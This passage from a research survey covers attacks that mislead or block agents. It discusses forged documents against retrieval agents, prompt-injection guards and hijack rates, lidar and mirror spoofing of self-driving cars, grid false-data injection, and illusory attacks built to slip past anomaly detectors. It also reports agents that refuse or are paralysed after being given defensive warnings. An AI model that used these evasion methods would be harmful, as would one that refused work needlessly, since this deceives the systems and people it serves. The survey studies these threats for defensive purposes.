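The warning reduced adoption in all 15 combinations of model and question set, and increased paralysis in 12. On average, adoption fell by 27 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 15 points, a little more than half of that drop, and paralysis rose by about nine, roughly a third of it. Other failures accounted for the rest.

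On MuSiQue, the hardest of the question sets to answer from memory, the warning cut DeepSeek-V3.2's adoption from 44% to 27%, but its paralysis rose from 10% to 31% and its accuracy fell from 44% to 41%. On the same questions, GLM-5.1's adoption fell from 52% to 6% and its paralysis from 7% to 2%. Averaged over all three sets, the warning brought GLM-5.1's accuracy to 81%, almost the 83% it reached with no attack, although its paralysis rose on one set from 2% to 8%.

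The same warning had a different effect against FactSwap, a cruder attack that copies a genuine document and replaces the key name or fact. The warning lowered paralysis in 11 of the 15 combinations, from an average of about 12% to 10%, and hardly changed adoption, which was already below 10%. Warnings therefore do not always make agents refuse more. A likely explanation is that an agent can dismiss a clumsy forgery and still answer, while a convincing one leaves it suspicious but unable to decide which document is false.

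### An attacker free to choose

Wang and colleagues also built an attacker in which a language model wrote strategies for forging documents, tested them, and kept those that led to either adoption or paralysis, giving neither priority. In its first round, this attacker paralysed unwarned agents on 48% of questions and deceived them on 27%. AuthChain, which aims to deceive, had paralysed them on 5% and deceived them on 51%.

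Warning the agents about these strategies again had opposite effects on different models. On HotpotQA, another of the question sets, DeepSeek-V3.2's adoption fell from 24% to 7%, but its paralysis rose from 65% to 82%. GLM-5.1's adoption fell from 12% to 3%, and its paralysis fell from 57% to 13%.

The agents' instructions account for much of why the attacker's results make blocking look easier than false reassurance, so they only weakly support the pattern in the package example, where blocking took one forgery and false reassurance took six. The instructions required the agent to refuse whenever documents clearly contradicted each other on a key fact, and not to judge which was more credible. This rule requires unanimity, so one dissenting document is enough to block an answer however many others agree. The instructions also forbade the agent to use its own knowledge, although Qwen3-Max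 could answer 74% of the HotpotQA questions without any documents. An agent allowed to weigh sources and use its own knowledge would probably refuse less often, though it might also be deceived more often.

The warning complicated those instructions, because it told the agent to distrust some documents and check them against others. GLM-5.1 may have followed the warning and disregarded a forgery, while DeepSeek-V3.2 followed the rule about contradictions. If so, part of the difference between them comes from how they resolved the conflicting instructions. Extended reasoning might have helped the models settle contradictions, but the researchers had switched it off.

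### How far the numbers can be trusted

With 100 questions per set, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points. Qwen3-Max's rise in paralysis from 4% to 6% on HotpotQA could therefore easily be chance. DeepSeek-V3.2's rise from 10% to 31% is too large to be chance. The increase in 12 of 15 combinations is also unlikely to be chance, even though the results aren't fully independent because the models answered the same questions.

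The language model that judged the outcomes seems reliable enough for this purpose. Two people and two other models relabelled 100 records, and each agreed with it on 96 or 97. The researchers inspected the disagreements and found that the judge had underestimated the attack's effect. In one case, a forged document claimed that the information was missing and the agent declined to answer, but the judge recorded no effect. Jamming works the same way, so the paralysis rate may miss some attacks that block an answer without creating a contradiction.

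The experiment shows that a defence against deception can turn some deceptions into refusals, and the size of this effect depends heavily on the model. It doesn't establish a fixed trade-off between the two, since GLM-5.1 avoided most of the added refusals. The main results also don't include warned agents working only with genuine documents, so it is unknown how much the warning impairs agents when there is no attack.

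### Guards against injected instructions

Research on indirect prompt injection offers more evidence about how much defences interfere with an agent's work. Many of these studies use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office and banking tasks while some of the content they read contains hidden commands. It measures how often the agent obeys the attacker, here called the hijack rate, and how often it completes the user's task with and without an attack.

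*PIPETTE* (2026) describes two ways a defence can lower the completion rate. Detectors outside the model usually discard the whole observation when they find an injection, including data the task requires. Systems that isolate the agent from untrusted content can also block legitimate tool calls that depend on what the agent has read. *PIPETTE* instead trains the model to ignore the injected part and use the rest of the observation. On one model, Qwen3.6 27B, this barely changed the completion rate without an attack, from 93.8% to 92.8%, but under attacks that adapted to the defence, completion fell from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%.

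The quality of the detector matters a great deal. *CT0* (2026), a paper on language models for cybersecurity, compared three guards on 32 tasks and 64 attacked episodes:

| Guard | Hijacks in 64 attacked episodes | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 of 32 |
| First model-based guard | 4 | 13 of 32 |
| Second model-based guard | 2 | 22 of 32 |

The second guard was better on both measures, so the first one's drawback was avoidable. A third guard, which searched for fixed patterns of text, prevented every hijack, but with it the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 when it had no guard. An attacker who can't take over this agent can still stop it by planting text that matches the guard's patterns.

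Training a model to resist injections can also reduce how often it completes its tasks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an existing defence, Meta-SecAlign, cut the hijack rate of a small Llama model on messaging tasks from 24% to 3%, but the model's completion rate on those tasks without an attack fell from 52% to 29%. The paper's own method raised completion on banking tasks from 25% to 44% and cut hijacks there from 27% to 6%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes training that rewards a model both for resisting the injection and for finishing the user's task. Rewarding only resistance would not have discouraged the model from abandoning the task. The training reduced adaptive hijacks of the small model Qwen3 4B to 2.9%, while completion under attack fell only slightly, from 57.5% to 55.8%.

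### What current system cards measure

AI companies usually release a model with a system card, a document describing its abilities and safety tests. Recent cards and related reports put hijack rates at a few per cent or less. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites OpenAI's October figures, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The companies used different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

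A persistent attacker can succeed even when the success rate is low. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 24 attempts would give an even chance of at least one hijack. Standard tests may also have become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, so OpenAI trained another model to search for new attacks. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, advertises successful attacks on models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

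Hijack rates are also a poor measure of false belief, because an agent can ignore every hidden command and still believe a forged document. GPT-5.2 got 39% of its verdicts wrong when half the passages were forged, though none of them needed to contain an instruction. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September card, notes that resistance to indirect injection had improved but Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation it could not verify. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign made such a claim.

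None of these rates measures how often planted content makes an agent stop. If an agent abandons its task when it meets an injection, that counts as a success in any measure that counts only hijacks, because the agent has not obeyed the attacker. *FrontierBreach* lists data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems among the attacker's goals, but not stopping the agent's work. Companies do test for needless refusals, but mostly with harmless requests that nobody has tampered with. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model resists injections better than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably, but it also refuses more legitimate ones.

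*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) comes closer to measuring blocking, because it sorts failed tasks by the kind of failure. With no defence, a Claude Haiku model failed 10 tasks and refused none of them. With Llama Guard 4, a separate safety filter, it failed 20, 18 of them by refusing. A Llama model failed 45 tasks without a defence, 39 of them by refusing. Paraphrasing reduced its failures to 23 and eliminated the refusals. A Gemini model rarely refused outright, but 29 of its 50 failures were replies of fewer than 50 words, which the study classed as confusion and which a count of explicit refusals would have missed.

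## Spoofed signals in vehicles and control systems

Cars, drones and power grids act on physical measurements, which an attacker can corrupt with a laser, a mirror, a radio transmitter or a cardboard box. The attacker can make a car stop for a phantom obstacle or fail to stop for a real one. Stopping is riskier for a car than for most software agents, because braking hard on a motorway exit may cause a collision, whereas a research agent that declines a question can usually try again later.

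### Planners that must avoid every obstacle

In a self-driving car, perception software turns raw signals into a list of objects, and a planner decides whether to continue, change lanes or stop. The car usually continues only if the planner finds a path that clears every object by a safety margin. A single object can therefore stop the car even when the rest of the road is empty, much as a single alarming document can trigger a guardrail even when all the others are harmless.

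Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, searched for harmless objects that would stop a car in this way. They tested planners from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. Their attacker had to obey traffic rules and could only add ordinary things to the scene, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other cars. For each of eight driving situations, the researchers defined when a car has no reason to stop or give up a manoeuvre. For example, a car following its lane should keep going if every stationary object is outside the lane. A program then rearranged the objects within the attacker's limits until the planner stopped or gave up the manoeuvre without reason.

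The search found nine flaws, seven of which could stop the car permanently. One came from Apollo's rule of keeping 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object. In the narrowest city lanes, which are 2.7 metres wide, objects just outside both edges left 1.9 metres for a car that needed 2.11, so the planner treated an empty lane as blocked. Another flaw affected four-way stops, where Apollo could mistake bicycles parked beside the road for traffic that had arrived first and wait for them to leave.

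In simulation, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 metres short of two roadside boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car by hand along a marked lane in a car park, past a box and a rubbish bin. When they ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data, it decided to stop in every frame. The program that searched for failures gave the planners the exact position and size of every object, so the failures it found came from the decision rule and not from wrong information about the road.

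One of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake. The other eight came from overcautious margins and rules, and Wan and colleagues warn that relaxing these could cause collisions. Setting an action threshold involves the same trade-off. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks at low speed, when a car needs less room, which could make the planner harder to block without making it less safe.

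Cars in service have also stopped needlessly without an attacker. In a video that the researchers cite, traffic cones that were not blocking the road held up a Waymo robotaxi for more than ten minutes, although the car's display showed its surroundings correctly. The car twice requested help from remote operators, which made things worse, and a road crew eventually had to come.

### Phantom obstacles

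Most self-driving cars carry a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker who fires laser pulses at the sensor can make it register a surface that isn't there. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier physical experiments with such attacks. The attacks had ranges of between 1 and 15 metres, most of the targets were stationary, and none was a vehicle controlled by driving software.

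Sato's team used a roadside laser to project a phantom wall in front of a small self-driving test vehicle running Autoware at 15 km/h on a private road. The vehicle stopped and stayed stopped while the attack lasted. In a separate test, the team aimed the laser at a lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h, with no driving software in control. The laser produced about 1,000 false points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the phantom wall. A car at that speed needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time.

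To create a phantom this way, the attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire in each direction. Many newer lidars prevent this by varying the timing of their pulses. A mirror still works against these lidars because it returns the sensor's own light. The lidar calculates positions as if each pulse travelled in a straight line, so whatever the mirror reflects appears to be behind it.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested mirrors costing about $60 on a car running Autoware at 8 km/h in a closed car park. In every successful attack, the car stopped for an obstacle that did not exist. With the larger mirrors, the software identified the phantom as a vehicle with 65% to 74% confidence. With the smallest, it labelled the phantom "unknown" with low confidence, but the planning software still treated it as an obstacle. An attacker can therefore stop the car with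 only a low-confidence detection.

The researchers also report a rear-end collision, but only in simulation. The lead car braked from about 25 km/h to a stop in roughly a second, and the car behind followed a basic rule for keeping its distance. A more attentive follower might have stopped in time.

As a possible defence, Yahia and colleagues pointed a thermal camera at the phantom's location and saw no heat source. A planner that ignored every obstacle without a heat signature would be harder to block with phantoms, but it might drive into real objects such as a cardboard box, which can be as cool as the road.

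### Traffic cones on city streets

The clearest blocking attacks on cars in public service used traffic cones. In July 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel began placing cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis to protest against plans to expand the services. The cars stopped and typically stayed put until someone removed the cone.

A similar case occurred in Denver in autumn 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man who pulled in front of Waymo cars to stop them, placed cones around them and threw eggs at them. *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026) puts the number of incidents above 30. The man's car was registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo, but his motive is unknown. Waymo estimated its total costs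 at about $2,000, and the district attorney's office did not press charges.

The Denver cars were right to stop at first, because a real car was in the way, but the cones then kept them there. Waymo's software treats cones as marking areas the car must not enter. That rule is sensible near roadworks, but a cone does not show who put it there. The sensors detect the cone correctly, and the error is in treating it as an authorised road closure. Better lidar would not fix that error, and a car that ignored cones would endanger road workers.

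### Hiding a real obstacle

An attacker can falsely reassure a car by hiding a real obstacle from it. This attack generally has to last longer than a phantom, which can cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few frames. The obstacle must stay hidden until the car can no longer stop. The review *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists further conditions for a collision, including that the car relies mainly on its lidar when its sensors disagree.

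*You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an early method of hiding an obstacle from a lidar, which discards reflections from closer than a minimum range. The attacker forges reflections that seem to come from inside that range, and the sensor discards them and also loses the genuine reflections from the obstacle. This method requires precise timing, so newer sensors that vary their timing resist it. A later method sends pulses so rapidly that it needs no synchronisation, so on these newer sensors a laser can hide an obstacle more easily than it can create one.

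Some newer lidars also use pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether a returning pulse carries the sensor's own pattern. Sato and colleagues tried to hide a pedestrian from two lidars on a moving car, one of which, the Hesai AT128, had this protection. The pedestrian stood beside the lane, and the attack came from the roadside. These are the shares of observations in which the detection software missed the pedestrian, with the attacked car travelling at 60 km/h:

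| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attacked | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The attack on the Livox sensor worked almost until the car reached its braking distance. The attack on the Hesai sensor hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 metres, but between 20 and 30 metres the software missed the pedestrian about as often with the attack as without it. A car with the Hesai sensor might therefore still detect the pedestrian in time to brake.

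The team then tested whether the attack could cause a collision at 5 km/h, using the small Autoware vehicle and an inflatable dummy car. The vehicle stopped 7 metres from the dummy when there was no attack, but drove into it under attack. These experiments show separately that a laser can hide a pedestrian from a fast car and that hiding an obstacle can make a self-driving vehicle hit it, but none of them combined the two at speed. The researchers warned manufacturers before publishing and note that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences.

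Yahia and colleagues also used a mirror to hide a traffic cone. The reflected pulses made the area look like ordinary ground, so a check for missing data would not have detected the attack. But the car was stationary and the mirror stood in its path, so the experiment shows only that the software's map was wrong.

### Replayed readings

An attacker who has broken into a control system can also replace its readings electronically. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. According to the control-systems analyst Ralph Langner, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it interfered with the valves. The plant looked normal to its operators, and the automatic protection system received the same false readings.

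Each replayed reading was once true, so it will pass a check that the pressure is within its normal range. But repeating the recorded readings adds no new evidence about the plant's present state.

Unlike real measurements, a simple recording repeats the same random noise each time it is played and does not respond when someone changes a setting. An operator can therefore test for a replay by making a small change and checking whether the readings follow. A later section examines this test.

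### False readings that agree with one another

Power-grid operators can't measure everything directly, so they estimate the state of the grid from many meters and check whether the readings fit together. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker can change the estimate with false readings that pass this check, an attack they called false data injection.

Their analysis uses a linear model of the grid:

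z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings and x the unknown state. The matrix H describes what each meter would read for any given state, and e is random error. The control centre calculates the best-fitting state, x̂, by weighted least squares:

x̂ = Kz, where K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The standard bad-data test looks at the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those implied by the estimate. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, at least one meter is probably wrong.

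Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c and adds Hc to the readings. Multiplying K by H gives the identity matrix, so the new estimate is

K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is unchanged, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, whatever the threshold and however large c is. The attacker has supplied the readings that the meters would have given if the state had really shifted by c.

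For example, two power lines might carry 60 and 40 megawatts into a town, with one meter on each line and a third measuring the total, so the readings are 60, 40 and 100. If the attacker changes only the first reading to 90, the two line readings no longer add up to the total. Least squares with equal weights then estimates flows of 80 and 30, leaving residuals of 10, 10 and −10, and the test can raise an alarm. If the attacker also changes the total to 130, the readings agree, and the control centre accepts a flow of 90 megawatts on a line that carries 60.

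The attacker needed two of the three meters here. In general, with m meters and n unknown quantities, controlling any m − n + 1 meters is always enough. Each meter the attacker does not control adds one equation that c must satisfy to leave that meter's reading unchanged, and fewer than n such equations always have a non-zero solution. Fewer meters may be enough in practice, because each unknown usually affects only the meters near it. The next section discusses how many corrupted sensors an estimate can tolerate in general.

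The attacker must also know H, which depends on the grid's layout and the properties of its lines. Liu, Ning and Reiter tested the attack in simulations of standard test grids with up to 300 junctions. Real grids are not exactly linear, so a large false shift calculated from a linear model may leave a visible residual. Blocking is much easier, because an attacker who only wants to make the estimate unusable can alter the readings carelessly and let the test raise alarms.

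Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. A receiver works out its position and clock error from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, and can use extra satellites to check the result. Jamming drowns out the signals, which blocks a vehicle that depends on them. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits. If all the counterfeit signals point to the same false position, they have approximately the form Hc and pass the receiver's consistency check.

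In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used spoofed GPS signals to take a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. They gradually shifted the yacht's apparent position, and the crew corrected for a drift that was not happening, with no alarm to warn them. Airline crews have encountered spoofed signals on regular flights near conflict zones since 2023.

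A vehicle can also locate itself without satellites by matching lidar scans to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated a laser attack on this method using a real robot travelling a long distance. Lidar is therefore a useful cross-check on satellite navigation only if the attacker can't spoof both.

### False observations that fit the agent's expectations

An agent that acts on its surroundings can compare each observation with what its last action should have caused. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied attackers who anticipate this comparison. Their victims were trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The attacker replaces the agent's observations in order to

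minimise the agent's expected reward, subject to KL(P ‖ P′) ≤ ε

P is the probability distribution of everything the agent sees and does without an attack, and P′ is the distribution under attack. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-likelihood ratio between them, so it measures how much evidence of tampering the observations provide. If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical. Every observation is then equally likely with or without an attack, so no detector can do better than guessing, however long it runs.

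The researchers illustrate this with a one-step task. The world is in state A one third of the time and state B two thirds of the time, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state it sees. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees A twice as often as it should, which makes the attack detectable. A subtler attacker always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A one third of the time, as it would without an attack, but it is wrong two thirds of the time and its expected reward falls to 1/6.

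For longer tasks, the attacker can invent a false starting state and use the environment's real rules to calculate each later observation from the agent's actions. Unlike Stuxnet's recording, these false observations change in response to what the agent does, so a test action would not expose them as long as the attacker sees the action, knows how the environment should react and controls everything the agent observes.

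Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their detector, trained on normal behaviour, raised a false alarm in 3% of cases. It caught earlier types of attack almost every time but rarely caught illusory ones. These illusory attacks were not perfect, and the researchers had adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity, so a better detector would catch some of them. Ten people who watched short videos of two of the tasks also spotted the earlier attacks, but they were about as likely to find a normal run suspicious as an illusory attack. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference.

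Anomaly detection can therefore flag improbable observations, but it can't identify false ones that look probable. It still limits the damage, because an attacker who must stay inconspicuous has fewer false observations to choose from. In the one-step task, that restriction preserved a sixth of the agent's reward. Detecting a perfect illusion requires information that the attacker doesn't control, such as readings from a protected sensor, so the researchers recommend securing the hardware and the wider system as well as improving detectors.

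Their scoring gives the attacker no credit once the detector raises an alarm, which makes sense if the attacker wants to deceive the agent. But if the agent stops when the alarm goes off, an attacker who wants to block it can do so by triggering the alarm with a crude attack.

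## Breakdown points and bounded evidence

An agent that can't tell which of its observations are false can still limit how far a few false ones move its conclusions. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly to deal with faulty instruments and copying errors. Their main measure is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted observations that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad. It is defined for the worst possible errors, so it covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

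### The mean and the median of five readings

David Donoho and Peter Huber defined the breakdown point for a finite set of data in 1983. Suppose an agent calculates an estimate T from n observations X, and an attacker replaces m of them with any values, which gives the altered data X′. The breakdown point is

the smallest m/n for which |T(X′) − T(X)| has no upper limit

Suppose five thermometers in a machine read 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C, giving a mean of 20. If an attacker changes the last reading to 1,022, the mean becomes 220. Forging one reading in five can move the mean by any amount, so its breakdown point is 1/5.

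The median is also 20. An attacker who replaces two readings can move it down to 18 or up to 22, but never outside the range of the honest readings. An attacker who replaces three can make the middle value a forged one and set it to anything. The median of five readings therefore has a breakdown point of 3/5. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, instead counts the largest fraction of forged readings that an estimate can tolerate, which gives 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median. For large data sets, the median's breakdown point is one half under both conventions.

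No estimate that follows honest readings, whatever their values, can have a breakdown point above about one half. Suppose four thermometers read 20, 20, 1,020 and 1,020. The true temperature may be 20, with both readings of 1,020 forged, or it may be 1,020, with both readings of 20 forged. The data are the same in both cases, so no calculation can give an answer close to the truth in both. An estimate that always equals 20 is unaffected by forgeries because it ignores the thermometers.

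Rules that go by the most extreme reading, such as a planner that stops for any obstacle, break as easily as the mean.

### One reading against a Gaussian posterior

Bayes' rule offers no protection by itself. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, show this for an agent that estimates an unknown quantity θ from n readings. The agent assumes that each reading equals θ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its prior for θ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the readings X₁ to Xₙ, its posterior (its updated belief) is a Gaussian with

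mean = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/(n + 1) and variance = 1/(n + 1)

Changing one reading by d moves the mean by d/(n + 1), and d has no limit. With five readings, a forgery that is off by 600 moves the mean by 100. The variance depends only on the number of readings, so the standard deviation stays at about 0.4 and the agent is as confident as before. A single forged observation is therefore enough for a false-reassurance attack.

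The same thing happens when the agent chooses between two hypotheses. If it compares θ = 1 with θ = 0, a reading of x adds x − ½ to its log-odds. A reading of 10.5 therefore multiplies the odds in favour of θ = 1 by about 22,000. Yet that reading is very improbable under both hypotheses, and more likely means that the sensor is broken.

### Limiting the pull of each reading

Marusic and colleagues study a wider family of posteriors in which the statistician chooses how strongly a distant reading counts:

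posterior for θ ∝ prior for θ × exp(−[ρ(X₁ − θ) + … + ρ(Xₙ − θ)])

The function ρ is a loss that measures how badly a reading fits a value of θ. Choosing ρ(x) = x²/2 gives the ordinary Gaussian posterior. The slope of ρ, called the score, is how strongly a reading pulls the estimate towards itself. With a squared loss, the pull grows with distance, so one forged reading can do unlimited damage. Huber's loss is quadratic up to a chosen distance c and linear beyond it, so no reading pulls harder than c. With the absolute loss, ρ(x) = |x|, every reading pulls equally hard.

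Their posterior breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted readings that can move the whole posterior infinitely far. They measure the movement by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other. The ordinary Gaussian posterior has a breakdown point of 1/n. For a symmetric, convex loss with a bounded score, the answer depends on the prior:

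| Prior | Posterior breakdown point |
|---|---|
| Flat (every value equally plausible) | 1/2 |
| Tails that fall off exponentially | At least 1/2, approaching 1/2 as readings accumulate |
| Tails that fall off faster, such as a Gaussian | None: even corrupting every reading can't move the posterior infinitely far |

For a flat prior, the result agrees with *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984), which proved a breakdown point of 1/2 for single estimates. The result concerns one unknown quantity. With several, a bounded score does not in general guarantee a breakdown point of 1/2 for the corresponding estimates.

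Limiting outliers can also make an agent less accurate when nobody is attacking it. One method that Marusic and colleagues examine gives each observation its own adjustable weight, so that surprising ones count for less. The method still converges on the true value with Gaussian data, but not with exponential data, such as waiting times that are mostly short and occasionally very long. It discounts genuine long waits as if they were errors, so it converges on the wrong value however much uncorrupted data it receives. A correction calculated from the model can remove this kind of bias, but only if the statistician knows to look for it.

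### Posteriors that can't be broken

The last row of the table looks like the best result and is close to the worst. Take the absolute loss, the Gaussian prior from before, and an attacker who replaces all n readings with enormous values. Each reading pulls upwards with a strength of 1, so the posterior is proportional to

exp(nθ − θ²/2)

which is a Gaussian with mean n and standard deviation 1. If the agent has 100 readings, the attacker moves its estimate to 100, a value that the prior treated as practically impossible, and the agent is confident in it. The estimate is finite, so by definition nothing has broken.

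Some popular losses stop growing beyond a certain distance. Posteriors built on them can't break down either. Marusic and colleagues call this undesirable because it keeps the posterior from showing a catastrophic failure, and they recommend losses that keep growing.

Hooker and Vidyashankar (2011) had encountered the same difficulty in *Bayesian Model Robustness via Disparities*. They replaced the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a disparity, a measure of how much the overall shape of the data differs from the shape the model predicts. Because disparities have an upper limit, their estimates had a breakdown point of 1 by the traditional definition. They proposed a different definition, based on the worst displacement as the number of observations grows, which gave a breakdown point of 1/2.

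The example above shows why the second definition is more useful. If an attacker forges 60 of 100 readings, the 60 pull the posterior upwards, the 40 honest ones pull it back, and it settles around 20. With 600 forgeries among 1,000 readings, it settles around 200. If the attacker forges only 40% of the readings, the posterior stays among the honest ones however many readings there are. The limit is therefore one half, which the prior had obscured.

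### Clipping likelihood ratios

An agent deciding whether to install a package chooses between two hypotheses, and Huber published a test for such choices in 1965. He assumed that most observations follow one of two known distributions but that a fraction ε may be anything. The test that performs best against the worst such contamination multiplies likelihood ratios, as the ordinary test does, but first lowers any ratio above an upper limit to that limit and raises any ratio below a lower limit to that limit.

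The limits follow from ε. If honest sources are right 80% of the time, as in the package example, and every forged report points the wrong way, the most that a report of "safe" can be worth is

0.8(1 − ε) / (0.2(1 − ε) + ε)

If reports are 80% accurate and none are forged, each favourable report multiplies the agent's odds that an action is safe by 4. This factor falls to 2.6 if the agent allows for 10% of reports being forged in the most misleading way, and to 1.8 at 20%. At 37.5% it is 1, so the reports provide no evidence. Starting from even odds, an agent with a 95% threshold needs three favourable reports if it assumes no forgeries, four if it allows for 10%, and six if it allows for 20%. It has to collect this extra evidence even when nobody is attacking it.

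A simpler defence is a fixed cap on how much weight the agent gives any one report. Without a cap, a single forged source that the agent rates at 10,000 to 1 can get an unsafe package installed despite three honest warnings. With every report capped at 4 to 1, the attacker again needs six forgeries. The cap does not prevent blocking, which still takes only one forgery.

The breakdown point of one half appears only when honest evidence is plentiful. These figures assume a cap of 4, a 95% threshold and honest sources that are all correct:

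| Honest sources | Forgeries that block a safe package | Share of all reports | Forgeries that pass an unsafe one | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 6 | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 38% | 8 | 62% |
| 10 | 8 | 44% | 13 | 57% |
| 20 | 18 | 47% | 23 | 53% |

Lowering the cap further makes blocking easier, because the cap applies to honest reports too. At a cap of 2, three honest endorsements are together worth only 8 to 1, which is never enough for the agent to install anything. A cap also underweights strong evidence. A valid cryptographic signature from the package's maintainers might justify odds of 1,000 to 1, but a cap of 4 would give it the same weight as a blog post. Exempting evidence that an attacker can't forge makes sense if the agent can recognise it. A cap on each source limits an attacker only if the attacker can't pose as several sources.

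Hooker and Vidyashankar conjecture that no disparity computed as a sum over individual observations can both resist outliers and use honest data with full efficiency. Their conjecture is about estimates, not tests, but a clipped running sum of log-odds involves the same compromise between resisting outliers and efficiency.

### Pooling probabilities

Some sources report a probability rather than a verdict. An agent can average the probabilities (a linear pool), average the log-odds and convert the result back (a logarithmic pool), or take the median. Suppose five honest sources put the probability that a package is safe at 96%, 97%, 97%, 98% and 98%, and an attacker then takes over one of the last two:

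| Rule | All honest | Attacker reports 1% | Attacker reports 0% | Sources needed to force the result to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 97.2% | 77.8% | 77.6% | 5 |
| Logarithmic pool | 97.3% | 86.8% | 0% | 1 |
| Median | 97% | 97% | 97% | 3 |

A probability of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so a single report of zero vetoes all other evidence in a logarithmic pool. A report of 100% does the same in the other direction. Limiting reports to between 1% and 99% removes the veto, but the pool still falls to 86.8%, so an agent with a 95% threshold still stops.

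The linear pool is technically the hardest of the three to break, since its average reaches zero only if every source reports zero. Yet it is easy to block. If all honest sources report 97%, one report of zero pulls the average below 95% unless the agent has at least 49 sources. False reassurance is difficult. If honest sources put a dangerous package at 3%, an attacker who controls four of five sources can raise the average only to 80.6%.

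In this example, the median resists both attacks until the attacker controls three sources. But all three rules lose the benefit of independent evidence. If five independent sources each justify moving from even odds to 80%, together they justify odds of 1,024 to 1, yet each rule would still give 80%. Pooling suits sources that have judged the same evidence, but for independent evidence the agent needs the running sum, with limits on each term.

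### When half the sensors report the opposite

A network of sensors can lose all its value to an attacker who controls only half of it. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, consider sensors that each decide whether something, say an intruder, is present and send a one-bit report to a central receiver. A sensor detects an intruder with probability P_d if there is one and raises a false alarm with probability P_f if there is none. An attacker controls a fraction α of the sensors and makes them report the opposite of what they detect. The probability that a report says "intruder" is then

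with an intruder: (1 − α)P_d + α(1 − P_d)

without one: (1 − α)P_f + α(1 − P_f)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

(1 − 2α)(P_d − P_f)

When the attacker controls half the sensors (α = ½), every report is as probable with an intruder as without one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the receiver is left with its prior. Adding more sensors doesn't help if the attacker controls half of those too. Kailkhura and colleagues call the receiver "blind" at this point.

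The derivation assumes that the sensors are equally good and that their errors are independent once the truth is fixed. The receiver knows what fraction of the sensors the attacker controls but not which ones. An attacker that controls more than half should not reverse every report, because a receiver that knew this could flip them back. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, show that such an attacker should reverse only enough reports to bring the likelihood ratio to 1. An attacker that controls less than half does the most damage in large networks by reversing every report.

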